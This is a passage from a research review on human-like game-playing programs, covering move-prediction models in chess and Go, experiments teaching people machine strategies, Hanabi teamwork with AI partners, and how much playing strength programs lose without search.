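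Search had a much larger effect on the results of games than on prediction. With some settings that improved prediction, the program with search also won more than 90 percent of games against the same network without it. In most positions the two programs presumably choose the same move, but search prevents occasional blunders that lose the game. This also explains how Maia can match more than half the moves of players rated 1900 and still, as Jacob and colleagues note, play hundreds of rating points below their level.

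There was a similar trade-off in Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players all move at once, played here without negotiation. The program looked one turn ahead and considered up to 30 likely actions for each player. With a fairly strong pull towards human play, it predicted people's moves as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weak pull, it scored about 5 percent more than unrestricted search and predicted people's moves about 6 percent better. However, search did not clearly predict human moves better than imitation in Diplomacy, although it had in chess and Go.

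### Searching for longer where people think for longer

People think longer about positions where planning helps more, but a program with a fixed number of rollouts searches every position equally. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program that varies its search as people do. Its network was trained on 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. The network predicts the next move, the outcome of the game and how many seconds a person would think. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones. The adaptive version of Allie sets the number of rollouts in proportion to the predicted thinking time, with an average of 50 per move. It also adjusts c so that longer searches still favour human moves as strongly.

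Zhang and colleagues then put four versions of Allie on Lichess, along with Maia, and collected 7,483 games against 2,412 people. They wanted each program to play at its opponent's level. They grouped opponents into 200-point rating bands and estimated the program's rating from its results in each band. The skill gap was the difference between that estimate and the opponents' average rating.

| Program | How it chose a move | Mean gap | Largest gap | Level against 1100 players | Level against 2500 players |
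|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | Used the version nearest the players' rating | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | Drew from the moves predicted at the opponent's rating | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, likeliest move | Took the likeliest move for a player rated 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | Ran 50 rollouts | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | Ran 50 rollouts on average, more where people think longer | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

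Search helped Allie match experts but made it a slightly worse match for beginners. Against players rated 2500, who are in the top half percent on Lichess, none of the programs without search came close to the right level. Even the version of Allie that always chose a 2500 player's most likely move performed at only 2260. Adaptive search solved this problem and played about 210 points better than fixed search with the same average number of rollouts. Against players rated 1100, Allie was 34 points too strong without search and 96 points too strong with adaptive search.

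Search barely changed how often Allie matched human moves. It matched 55.7 percent without search and 55.9 percent with either kind. The adaptive version was clearly better at predicting moves only for players rated about 2300 and above.

After their games, some players filled in a survey. One was glad that Allie made human mistakes rather than the absurd ones of Stockfish's lowest level. Another, who had faced the version that plays the most likely move, wrote that a novice might overlook a fork but would never give up a queen for no reason. Of those who answered, 28.9 percent strongly agreed that Allie played like a human, compared with 24.8 percent for Maia. Zhang and colleagues caution that the players all knew they were facing a program, which may have influenced their answers. For instance, players often complained that Allie blundered late in the game, although its predictions of human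 moves were most accurate there.

### Better imitation without search

Improvements to the imitating network have since raised accuracy more than Allie's search did. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Maia-3, which matches 57.1 percent of human moves without search and has fewer than a quarter as many parameters as Allie. The paper used the same 884,049 test positions as Zhang and colleagues, so the figures are directly comparable. On these positions, the original Maia scored 51.6 percent, its successor Maia-2 scored 52.0, and GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI language model not designed to play chess, scored 53.7.

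Part of the improvement comes from a design that represents the board as 64 squares and learns how they relate, for example along a bishop's diagonals. Monroe and colleagues also gave the network the seven previous positions, which raised its accuracy substantially. In principle, the best move depends only on the current position and a few details, such as the right to castle. But earlier positions help predict what a person will play, because the player may be following a plan or have revealed a weakness.

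*Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) measured how much this context improves predictions of players' moves. A network given only the board and the players' ratings matched 47.6 percent of moves in rapid games, which are slower than blitz. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.9 percent, and adding the time control and remaining time raised it to 55.2 percent. The improvement was at least seven percentage points at every skill level, and most of the benefit of the earlier moves came from the last five. These gains are several times larger than any that Jacob and colleagues got from adding search, so knowing what a player has just been doing seems to help predict her next move more than calculating what she should do.

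Maia-3 predicts more than half of people's moves without an explicit search, which makes it harder to argue that a human-like program has to search about as far ahead as a person does. The results don't rule out that people calculate when they play, or that the network does some look-ahead internally.

### Engine calculations and the strongest players

The strongest players are the main exception. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) adds engine calculations to a smaller version of Maia-3. Stockfish evaluates the 16 moves with the highest Maia-3 probabilities to a nominal depth of 14 plies, and a small network uses these evaluations to adjust the probabilities. For blitz players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy in predicting moves from 60.1 to 66.1 percent.

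The next table covers blitz and rapid games together and uses a version of Matilda that also adapts to each player's style.

| Rating | Maia-3 | Matilda | Positions with engine data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 62.4% | 62.5% | Rapid games only |
| 2600–2700 | 62.8% | 63.0% | Rapid games only |
| 2700–2800 | 62.9% | 63.1% | Rapid games only |
| 2800–2900 | 60.8% | 62.3% | All |
| 2900–3000 | 59.8% | 64.1% | All |
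| Above 3000 | 61.1% | 68.4% | All |

Below 2800, Carlson had engine evaluations only for rapid games, which made up a few percent of the positions, so Matilda had almost nothing to add to Maia-3. The small gains there are therefore weak evidence about whether engine data would help, and these figures don't show that calculation begins to matter at 2800. In the 2700–2800 band, Matilda improved Maia-3's predictions much more in rapid games than in blitz, but this is hard to interpret because Maia-3 had trained only on blitz and had more room for improvement in rapid.

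The evidence that the engine data caused the gains is stronger for players rated above 2800. Carlson trained two smaller versions of Matilda on the same data, one with engine evaluations and one without. He compared their log loss, which is high when a program gives a low probability to the move the person played. Without the evaluations, log loss was only about 0.5 percent lower than Maia-3's. Adding them reduced it by a further 2.3 percent for players rated 2800–2900, 5.1 percent for those rated 2900–3000 and 9.6 percent for those above 3000.

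The engine's evaluations improved the predictions only where players chose the engine's top move. The largest gain, 41 percent, came in positions where Maia-3's top move was a tactical mistake and the player chose the engine's instead. Where players chose any move other than the engine's, the evaluations made the predictions about 4 percent worse. Engine calculations therefore predict elite players well mainly because those players often find the best move.

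Cheating could produce the same pattern, because players who secretly consult an engine will play its moves. Most positions in the raw data for players above 3000 came from declared chess programs or from accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed both kinds of account, which left 105 people above 3000 in the main test, but some cheats may have escaped detection. A second experiment, on Go, suggests that cheating is less likely to explain the whole effect. Search data improved predictions of professional moves by about 2 percent, both in games from 2025 and in games from 2014–15, before Go programs could beat top professionals. It made no measurable difference for strong amateurs, but Carlson used a different search procedure for their games, so the comparison is not exact.

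Matilda's search exceeds human scale. Fourteen plies is more than twice the range estimated for people in four-in-a-row, and Stockfish examines far more positions than any person could. When Carlson increased the depth to 21 plies without retraining, the predictions stayed about the same for players rated between 2800 and 3000 and improved slightly above 3000. Matilda's play stays human because it takes a list of 16 moves from Maia-3, which included the move played in 99.7 percent of positions above 3000. A program can search deeply and still choose as people do if it searches among the moves that people consider and has learned how often they find the best one.

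### What move-matching accuracy leaves out

No program could score 100 percent, because people do not always make the same move in the same position, so 57 percent is closer to the best possible score than it may look. If players in some position castle 60 percent of the time and push a pawn 40 percent of the time, the best prediction is that they will castle, and it will be right 60 percent of the time. Otter's top-ranked move matches the player's in 55 percent of positions, and the player's move is among its top five in 91 percent.

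The same example shows why a program with a high score can still be unlike any real player. A program that castles every time gets the best possible score but never pushes the pawn. This problem affects serious mistakes most, because each particular blunder is rare. Tarun Kumar S reports that Otter predicts too few of them and regards this as a limitation of all such programs. For the same reason, the weakest versions of Maia seem to play better than the people they imitate when they always choose the most likely move, because the individual mistakes of many players average out. This matters if designers want a machine whose errors a supervisor will recognise, since the score captures errors least well.

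The score also counts every position equally. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that all their programs scored higher when one move was much stronger than the rest. Such a move is often obvious, like recapturing a piece. A program could therefore raise its score on obvious moves while its play at the turning point of the game remains hard to understand.

Some researchers have therefore tried to compare styles instead of single moves. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, adapted Maia-2 to imitate 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. Adding a search of 100 rollouts reduced its accuracy from 45.5 to 26.3 percent. But they also compared the overall range of moves that the program made with the range in the player's own games, using a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical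 and 1 when they have nothing in common. On this measure the difference fell from 0.141 to 0.101, so the program with search appeared closer to the player's style. (Two sets of games by the same player differed by 0.046 on average.)

Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that the search, or the way they simplified the positions, may have smoothed out differences without making the program more faithful to the player. Their measure also ignores which move was played in which position, so a program could score well by making the right kinds of moves at the wrong times. Someone who expected the program to play like Fischer would be wrong about nearly three moves in four.

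Like the studies of human planning, these tests measure how well machines predict people. They don't directly test whether people can predict machines, but they allow an estimate if we assume that a person predicts a program's move by asking what she would do in its place. She will then be right whenever the program makes the move she would have made. On that assumption, a typical player rated 1900 would correctly predict about 41 percent of moves by Stockfish at depth 15 and about 53 percent of moves by the best version of Maia. Her accuracy would be lower for sequences of several moves, and the relative difference between the programs would be larger. If each guess were independent of the others, she would correctly predict five moves in a row about 1 percent of the time with Stockfish and 4 percent with Maia.

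But people can also learn to predict a machine that doesn't play like them. A program that always played the first legal move in alphabetical order would rarely match a human move, yet anyone who knew the rule could predict it perfectly. People who work with a program for months might also learn its habits, even strange ones. Conversely, a program could imitate an average player very well and still surprise a supervisor whose own play was far from average. To find out how well people can anticipate these programs, researchers would have to ask players to predict each program's next move.

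## What people learn from machine strategies, and how well they predict them

Few researchers have asked people to predict a program's next move, but more have tested whether people do a task better after a machine shows them its strategy. These results are also relevant to prediction, because someone who has learned a machine's strategy can often tell what it will do next.

In the 1980s Michie proposed a standard that he called ultra-strong machine learning. A program meets it if it teaches people what it has discovered and they then do the task substantially better than people who learned on their own. Quinlan's decision tree would fail this standard however accurate it was, because the chess master who looked at it learned nothing.

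Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, made this standard measurable. Two groups study the same examples, but only one also gets an explanation based on rules that a machine has learned. Both groups then answer new questions, and the effect of the explanation is

accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

A positive result means people learned something from the machine, and a negative result means its explanation did harm, a possibility earlier studies had neglected.

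### The cognitive window

Michie's human window contains the programs that people can both understand and carry out in their heads. Ai and colleagues tried to quantify a similar region, which they call the cognitive window. It limits how complex a rule can be and how much work it can take to apply.

For the first bound, they treat a learner as someone who searches through possible rules for one that fits the examples. A rule consists of clauses, each of which gives the conditions under which something is true. If there are *m* templates for a clause, *p* basic concepts and at most *j* conditions in each clause, the number of possible rules with *n* clauses is

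m^n × p^((1+j)n).

Ai and colleagues conjectured that a rule does harm if it comes from a larger set than people can search, because people will learn only part of the rule. Their main experiment had four templates, two concepts and up to two conditions, which gives 32^n possible rules with n clauses. That is about a thousand rules with two clauses, a million with four and 34 billion with seven.

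The second bound concerns the number of symbols a person has to handle while applying the rule. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself, and working out the result of a single move takes 34. A rule can help only if applying it takes fewer symbols than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game.

A rule can save a player work in finding a win in two moves. Without one, the player has to try a move, consider each reply and check that a winning move would remain. The machine's rule is to make a move that leaves the player with two pairs and the opponent with none, where a pair is two of one player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The opponent can block only one of the two pairs. A player who knows the rule can count pairs on a single board instead of searching through replies.

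### The Island Game

The first three trials used noughts and crosses, with undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and online workers. Explanations had no consistent effect in any group. Ai and colleagues thought that the adults already knew the game too well to improve and that the explanations had overwhelmed the pupils.

They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories spread over three islands. Each territory is marked with one or more resources, and a player wins by holding all of one island or three territories with the same resource. Each territory corresponds to a square in noughts and crosses, so the same strategy works in both games, but few people notice the resemblance.

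Participants answered 15 questions, trained on nine examples and then answered 15 more. Each question showed a position they could win in one, two or three moves. During training, everyone chose between two moves and learned which was right. One group also saw text and pictures that explained why, which were generated from rules a program had learned by playing.

For their main sample, Ai and colleagues chose 58 online workers, 29 in each group, from a sample of 90 because their first scores were close to the average, which left room for improvement. On two-move wins, the group with explanations did better than the group without (p = 0.028, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect). On one-move wins, there was no difference. On three-move wins, both groups started level, but scores fell in the group with explanations (p = 0.005).

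The pattern fits the window. Applying the rule for one move takes at least as much work as looking for the win directly. The rule for two moves is short and saves work. The rule for three moves also saves work, but it has seven clauses when written out.

The evidence for the benefit is weaker than the evidence for the harm. If explanations had no effect, comparing three kinds of position would still produce at least one p-value of 0.028 or lower about 8 percent of the time. For 0.005, the figure is about 1.5 percent. Ai and colleagues also based their limits on complexity partly on the same experiment, inferring from some participants' descriptions of their strategies that online workers could manage about two clauses and students about four. A proper test would set those limits in advance and then try them on new people.

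A second sample, of thirteen students at the University of Bamberg, adds almost no evidence. After some dropped out and others were excluded for very high or low scores, only two students without explanations and seven with them remained. Comparing the two groups showed no significant effect.

A win in three moves is only five plies deep: three turns by the player and two by the opponent. Practised players of four-in-a-row seem to plan about that far ahead, but a written rule for such wins made these beginners worse. So limiting a machine's planning to human depth doesn't guarantee that people can learn its strategy from an explanation, at least in a single session.

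Better teaching may help people learn more complex rules from machines. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people with no background in programming learned to sort objects by weight using a balance scale. They were being taught merge sort, which splits a collection into small groups, puts each in order and then merges them. People who learned to merge first and to sort afterwards did better than people who learned in the opposite order, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing up the problem. Those who also saw machine-made explanations adapted their strategies to perform better. People may be able to learn a rule in stages when it is too complex to learn all at once, much as Michie's designers built WILLARD out of small modules.

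### Strategies that allow for the cost of thinking

The rules in the Island Game describe perfect play, and Ai and colleagues measured afterwards whether the rules suited people. Another approach is to account for human effort while the machine searches for a strategy. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, define the best strategy as the one that maximizes the expected value of the resulting decisions minus a penalty for the time and mental effort spent reaching them.

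Computing such a strategy starts with a model of planning. The planner faces branching routes with hidden rewards and pays a small fee for each click, which reveals one reward. A program uses reinforcement learning to find the best rule for choosing the next click and deciding when to stop. A second program approximates that rule with a logical formula, and a third turns the formula into step-by-step instructions in English.

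Their first experiment compared ways of presenting the same strategy. Twenty-one people received a flowchart for checking whether a possible click was allowed, and another 21 received written instructions on what to click and in what order. People with the flowchart followed the strategy in 69 percent of their clicks and took 32 seconds per problem. Those with the instructions followed it in 85 percent of their clicks and took 21 seconds.

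The second experiment used more realistic tasks, with 54 people working alone and 55 receiving machine-generated advice. In one task, they planned a road trip to any city with an airport and could pay $10 to look up a hotel's price. Most airport hotels cost at least $260, but one cost $20, and hotels along the way cost $30 to $45. The advice was to look up the most distant hotels first and stop once they found the lowest possible price. In the other task, people chose among three mortgages after revealing up to three interest rates, and the advice was to look at the rates for the final 25 years first.

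| Measure | Without advice | With advice | Effect size A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest mortgage chosen | 46.8% | 80.7% | 0.78 |
| Road trip score | 237 points | 276 points | 0.66 |
| Long-term rates examined first | 50.8% | 83.3% | 0.78 |
| Airport hotels examined first | 35.1% | 63.8% | 0.75 |

The effect size A is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the advice did better than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 would mean no effect. These gains are substantial for two sentences of advice that people were free to ignore. Many ignored it at least some of the time, and only about half of the clicks in the road trip followed it.

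However, the advice stayed on the screen throughout the task. Becker and colleagues concede that participants may have followed it without understanding why it worked, and they did not test anyone after removing it. By Michie's standard, the experiment shows that the machine gave good instructions, but not that it taught anybody. Becker and colleagues describe better evidence from Frederick Callaway and others, who built a tutor that praised people for good clicks and made them wait after bad ones. People trained this way also planned better in a different environment.

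The strategies people followed were simple, but the machine needed a lot of computation to find them. According to Becker and colleagues, working out the best strategy for a planner with limited resources is even harder than working out the best decision. A strict cap on the machine's computation could therefore stop it from finding the strategies that save people the most effort, so it may be better to limit the complexity of the strategies it gives them.

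### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero's search and computation were not limited to human scale, and it learned chess without human games, so it could well have found ideas that people don't have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas inside the program and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

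For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. They then looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger throughout the preferred line, and treated each such pattern as a candidate concept. To focus on ideas AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions where two strong versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

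Schut and colleagues next tested whether another machine could learn each candidate concept. They took an earlier copy of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts. A further filter removed 27.1 percent of the rest because they did not distinguish AlphaZero's games from human ones clearly enough, which left fewer than 2 percent of the candidates.

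Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then attempted puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
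| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

One puzzle shows what they had to learn. The grandmaster moved his bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, to tempt the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, then retreated to the grandmaster's square. Drawing the pawn forward slightly weakened the opponent's king, though the detour seemed to waste a move. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. The sacrifice gave it the better position because the pawn had advanced, and would otherwise have left it losing.

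The trial had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from differences between the two sets of puzzles. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They also say the players may have learned to look for strange moves in general, though they think grandmasters already do this. The players called the ideas clever or very nice, which shows that they enjoyed the puzzles but is not evidence that they learned from them.

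Nobody could say exactly what the grandmasters had learned. Schut and colleagues described one concept but admitted that it was not clear what its two example positions had in common. The players learned from worked solutions, somewhat as the young Peter Leko learned an endgame by playing against Thompson's table. This is encouraging for people who want to learn from machines with unlimited computation, but less useful to a supervisor who has to explain why a strategy is sound.

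The filters discarded ideas that would have been hard to pass on, which is part of what supporters of human-scale limits want a cap to achieve. Schut and colleagues applied them after AlphaZero had finished learning, so they didn't weaken its play. A cap on its training might have removed the ideas that the grandmasters found useful, since the researchers deliberately looked for ones that emerged late in training.

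### Go professionals after 2016

Go provides much more evidence. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol, who said afterwards that it had made him question whether the moves he knew were right. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021 to see whether their play changed.

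One study compared each player's move with the choice of KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It measured a move's quality as 100 minus the percentage points by which the move reduced the player's estimated chance of winning. It considered only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from machines. Move quality had hardly changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016.

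After AlphaGo, players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. For each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence never seen in any earlier game. Before AlphaGo, these new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09 points, because new moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

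Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the program's moves. About 40 percent of all human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60 percent also improved. Play got better between moves 21 and 50, although 99 percent of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. It also got better immediately after an opponent departed from the program's recommended line, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. Memorisation may still explain some of the improvement, especially in the opening, but it can't easily explain all of it.

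Using one Go program to evaluate players who have studied with similar programs may be circular. If the players had copied a harmless stylistic habit, KataGo might have scored it as an improvement. This probably accounts for little of the gain, since KataGo is far stronger than any person, but it makes the exact size of the gain uncertain.

The study also can't establish by itself that the programs caused the change, but two others make this more likely. The review *Computers and chess masters* reports that Choi and others found that the quality of play stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a strong program became freely available, and then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained much more than older ones. In the other study, Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their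 peers with access did.

The timing suggests that players learned less from watching a superhuman machine play than from experimenting with one. AlphaGo's games against Lee were public a year before the free program appeared. With their own program, players could try an idea, see how the estimated chance of winning changed, and test alternative moves. To learn from a machine this way, people need to be able to run thousands of such experiments, but they don't need explanations in words.

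People learned all this from systems much stronger than themselves. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the best human Elo rating below 3,900 and the rating of AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, at 5,185. A player rated that far below an opponent would expect to win less than one game in a thousand.

Limits on selection would have excluded some of what the players found most instructive. AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee was the 37th of their second game. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would have played it. A quantilizer that picked from the top 1 percent of human moves would therefore have had at most a 1 in 100 chance of playing it.

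These successes come from games with exact rules, clear results and experts who study for a living. A player who tries a new move finds out within hours whether it worked. A hospital manager or a diplomat who follows a machine's plan might wait years for the outcome and still not know whether the plan caused it. None of these studies compared a capped machine with an uncapped one on the same task, so they can't show how much people would have learned from a weaker machine.

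### Does learning make a machine easier to predict?

In the AlphaZero trial, the correct answer was whatever AlphaZero would play, so the scores also show how often the grandmasters anticipated its moves. They chose its move in 25 percent of positions before training and 47 percent after. The grandmasters were looking for the best move rather than trying to predict AlphaZero's, and Schut and colleagues had chosen positions in which its ideas were unusual. Even so, some of the best players in the world missed more than half of its moves after studying its solutions to 12 or 16 puzzles each.

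Researchers replayed three centuries of human Go games and found that players increasingly chose the same moves as an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero, with a steep rise from 2017. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests that people had copied the machine's solutions and passed them on. As players start to play more like a machine, they should find its next move easier to predict.

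A supervisor may therefore be able to anticipate an unlimited machine by learning to think more like it. This takes years in a field as closely studied as Go. But if most of what she knows about a task comes from the machine, she may also pick up its mistakes, and would then be less likely to notice them.

### Partners in Hanabi

In competitive games it doesn't matter whether people can anticipate a machine, and being unpredictable may even help it win. Anticipating the machine does matter when people work with it as a team. Researchers often study teamwork with Hanabi, a card game in which two or more players try to stack cards of each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and may communicate only through a limited supply of hints, such as pointing out all of a partner's red cards.

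A good hint has to convey more than its literal meaning. If I point to a single card, you may take it as advice to play that card now. This works only if I predicted you would read it that way. The score therefore indirectly measures how well the partners anticipate each other.

Programs that train with copies of themselves often develop conventions that no outsider shares. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired learning programs that had trained separately. The mixed pairs scored barely above zero, although each program played well with its own copies. Different conventions, rather than superior search, made the programs unintelligible to each other, and this can happen even when two programs are equally capable.

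Programs built from hand-written rules work better with people. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), the best of them, which used an explicit model of how a person would interpret a hint, averaged 15 points with human partners. Pairs of people on one website averaged 17, though online averages are not very reliable because people often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. People also considered the rule-based programs better teammates than learned ones, even though the learned programs by then played slightly better.

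That last finding is about people's preferences, which may not match the score. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, examined this difference in a trial with 241 people. They had 13 types of program play with one another, 125 games for each pairing, and measured how the programs behaved. They then chose eight programs as partners for the participants, who rated each partner on qualities such as trust, predictability and how much they liked playing with it.

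The score that a person and a program achieved together only weakly predicted how much the person liked the program. This supports a 2021 trial by some of the same researchers, which also suggested that people do not prefer a partner just because the team scores more. Three other measures predicted liking better: how varied the program's actions were, how well it played with other programs, and how often it made clearly good or clearly bad moves. For example, throwing away a card that the program has enough information to identify as playable is clearly bad, whatever the partner does.

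Siu and colleagues conclude that designers should train a program to avoid actions that a person might see as irrational, as well as to score highly. The argument for human-scale limits is similar, since a strange but brilliant move can look like a blunder to someone who can't follow the reasoning behind it. But a program that avoids such moves may only look more sensible, and people's ratings of predictability only record how predictable a partner seemed. To measure how well people predict a partner, researchers would have to stop the game and ask what the partner was about to do, as Collins and colleagues did with videos of human players.

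A newer trial has the same limitation. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based program derived from human play, and two with a program that had learned by playing alongside the rule-based one. The trial's purpose was to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. Two games also give people little time to learn a partner's habits, and they may be able to get used to a strange machine, as Go players did.

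### Limiting how far a partner reasons about you

Off-belief learning, a method of training Hanabi programs, lets a designer choose how many layers of reasoning about other players a program uses. A level 1 program acts only on what the cards and hints literally reveal, not on what its partner's actions might imply. A level 2 program chooses its moves as if its partner were at level 1, a level 3 program as if its partner were at level 2, and so on.

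Siu and colleagues included three of these levels in their trial. The table gives average scores from the games between programs, and how often each program made the plainly good move of playing a card that was certain to be playable, given the information it had. Other-Play is a learned program designed to avoid arbitrary private codes, and SmartBot follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions.

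| Program | Score with a copy of itself | Score with other kinds of program | Frequency of plainly good plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 12.5 | 0.13 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 14.8 | 0.12 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 13.5 | 0.11 |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 16.4 | 0.11 |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | 10.4 | 0.09 |

When programs played with copies of themselves, they did better at each higher level, and stopping at level 1 lowered the score by about 3 points out of 25. With unfamiliar partners, level 2 scored 1.3 points higher than level 4, but scores varied a lot from one partner to the next, so the gap may depend on which programs were in the pool. Still, a program that assumes four layers of reasoning would plausibly do badly with a partner who uses only one. Obviously good plays also became less common as the level rose, which may make the higher levels look less sensible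 to people.

This human-scale limit is unusual because it restricts only how deeply a machine reasons about its partner. The best level of reasoning probably depends on the partner. People who use words literally, as the weakest players seemed to do in the colour-naming experiment by Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, might work best with a program that reasons at one of the lower levels.

A program's scores with other programs do not reliably predict how people will respond to it. Other-Play did better than SmartBot with unfamiliar programs and slightly better with copies of itself, but Siu and colleagues included it because people had rated it poorly in earlier work. They had to leave out programs trained to imitate people because the developers had not released them. Those programs would have made the most interesting comparison, because imitation predicts human moves in chess so well.

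### Chess engines for weaker partners

A machine can also adapt to a weaker partner without reasoning at that partner's level. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) tested this in two team versions of chess, in which a strong engine must cooperate with a weaker one. Standard engines made poor partners because they choose moves as if they would also make all the later ones.

A made-up example shows the problem. Suppose one move gives the team a 90 percent chance of winning if the partner finds the right follow-up, but only a 20 percent chance if he doesn't. A quieter move gives a 65 percent chance either way. A strong engine that plans to make the follow-up itself will prefer the first move. If the partner would find the follow-up only 30 percent of the time, the team's real chance with that move is

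0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%,

so the quieter move is much better.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* describes three ways to build engines that account for the partner's mistakes and habits. In the team games, these engines beat a leading program based on AlphaZero. Compatibility made them weaker than that program in ordinary chess, but this matters only when the engine plays alone.

The results measure how well a team plays, and the weaker partners were also engines. A person might find the quieter moves easier to anticipate, since they leave less room for surprises, but she might also be confused when an engine passes up a win because it calculates that she probably couldn't complete it. To understand why a strong player made a second-rate move, she would need to know what the engine assumed about her skill.

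## What game programs lose without search, and what stays hidden in the network

An engine that allows for a weaker partner gives up some strength in ordinary chess. An engine without search gives up much more, and Elo ratings show how much. If one player's rating is D points below another's, the weaker player's expected score per game, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw, is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

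A gap of 200 points gives 0.24, so the weaker player takes about a quarter of the points.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, tested AlphaGo Zero, whose neural network proposes moves and estimates who will win, with and without search. With five seconds of Monte Carlo tree search per move, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185. When it always played the network's most probable move, its rating was 3,055. The 2,130-point gap implies that the network alone would win about one game in 211,000 against the full program (10^(2130/400) ≈ 211,000), though this is an extrapolation that would take too many games to check. Even so, the network's rating was only 89 points below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015.

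Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made a similar comparison in chess. The table gives ratings from their tournament.

| Program | Plays the network's top move | Evaluates the position after each legal move | Runs 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Playing only the network's top move, Leela would score about one point in 27 games against the version with 400 simulations, and AlphaZero about one in 55. The middle column is in effect a one-ply search, which recovers 126 rating points for Leela and 215 for AlphaZero. A human-scale cap would probably allow more search than that but less than 400 simulations, so the loss in playing strength should fall between these results.

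Better networks can make up for missing search. In 2026, Monroe and colleagues tested a new Leela network on a scale tied to the same reference program. It reached 2,374 when playing its top move and 2,466 with a one-ply search, which is close to the older AlphaZero's rating with 400 simulations. The Leela and AlphaZero ratings come from separate tournaments, so the comparison is approximate. Search was still useful, because the new network also made the full Leela engine, which uses search, more than 100 points stronger.

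### Training compute in place of search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training a program needs to make up for less search. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved copies at different stages of training.

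Between random play and perfect play, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Jones compares this with a simple model in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute draws two of every three numbers, so it has the highest two thirds of the time. With k times the compute, the chance of winning is k/(k + 1), which corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀ k Elo points. A tenfold advantage is therefore worth 400 points in the model, not far from the 500 that Jones measured. Jones regards the resemblance as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

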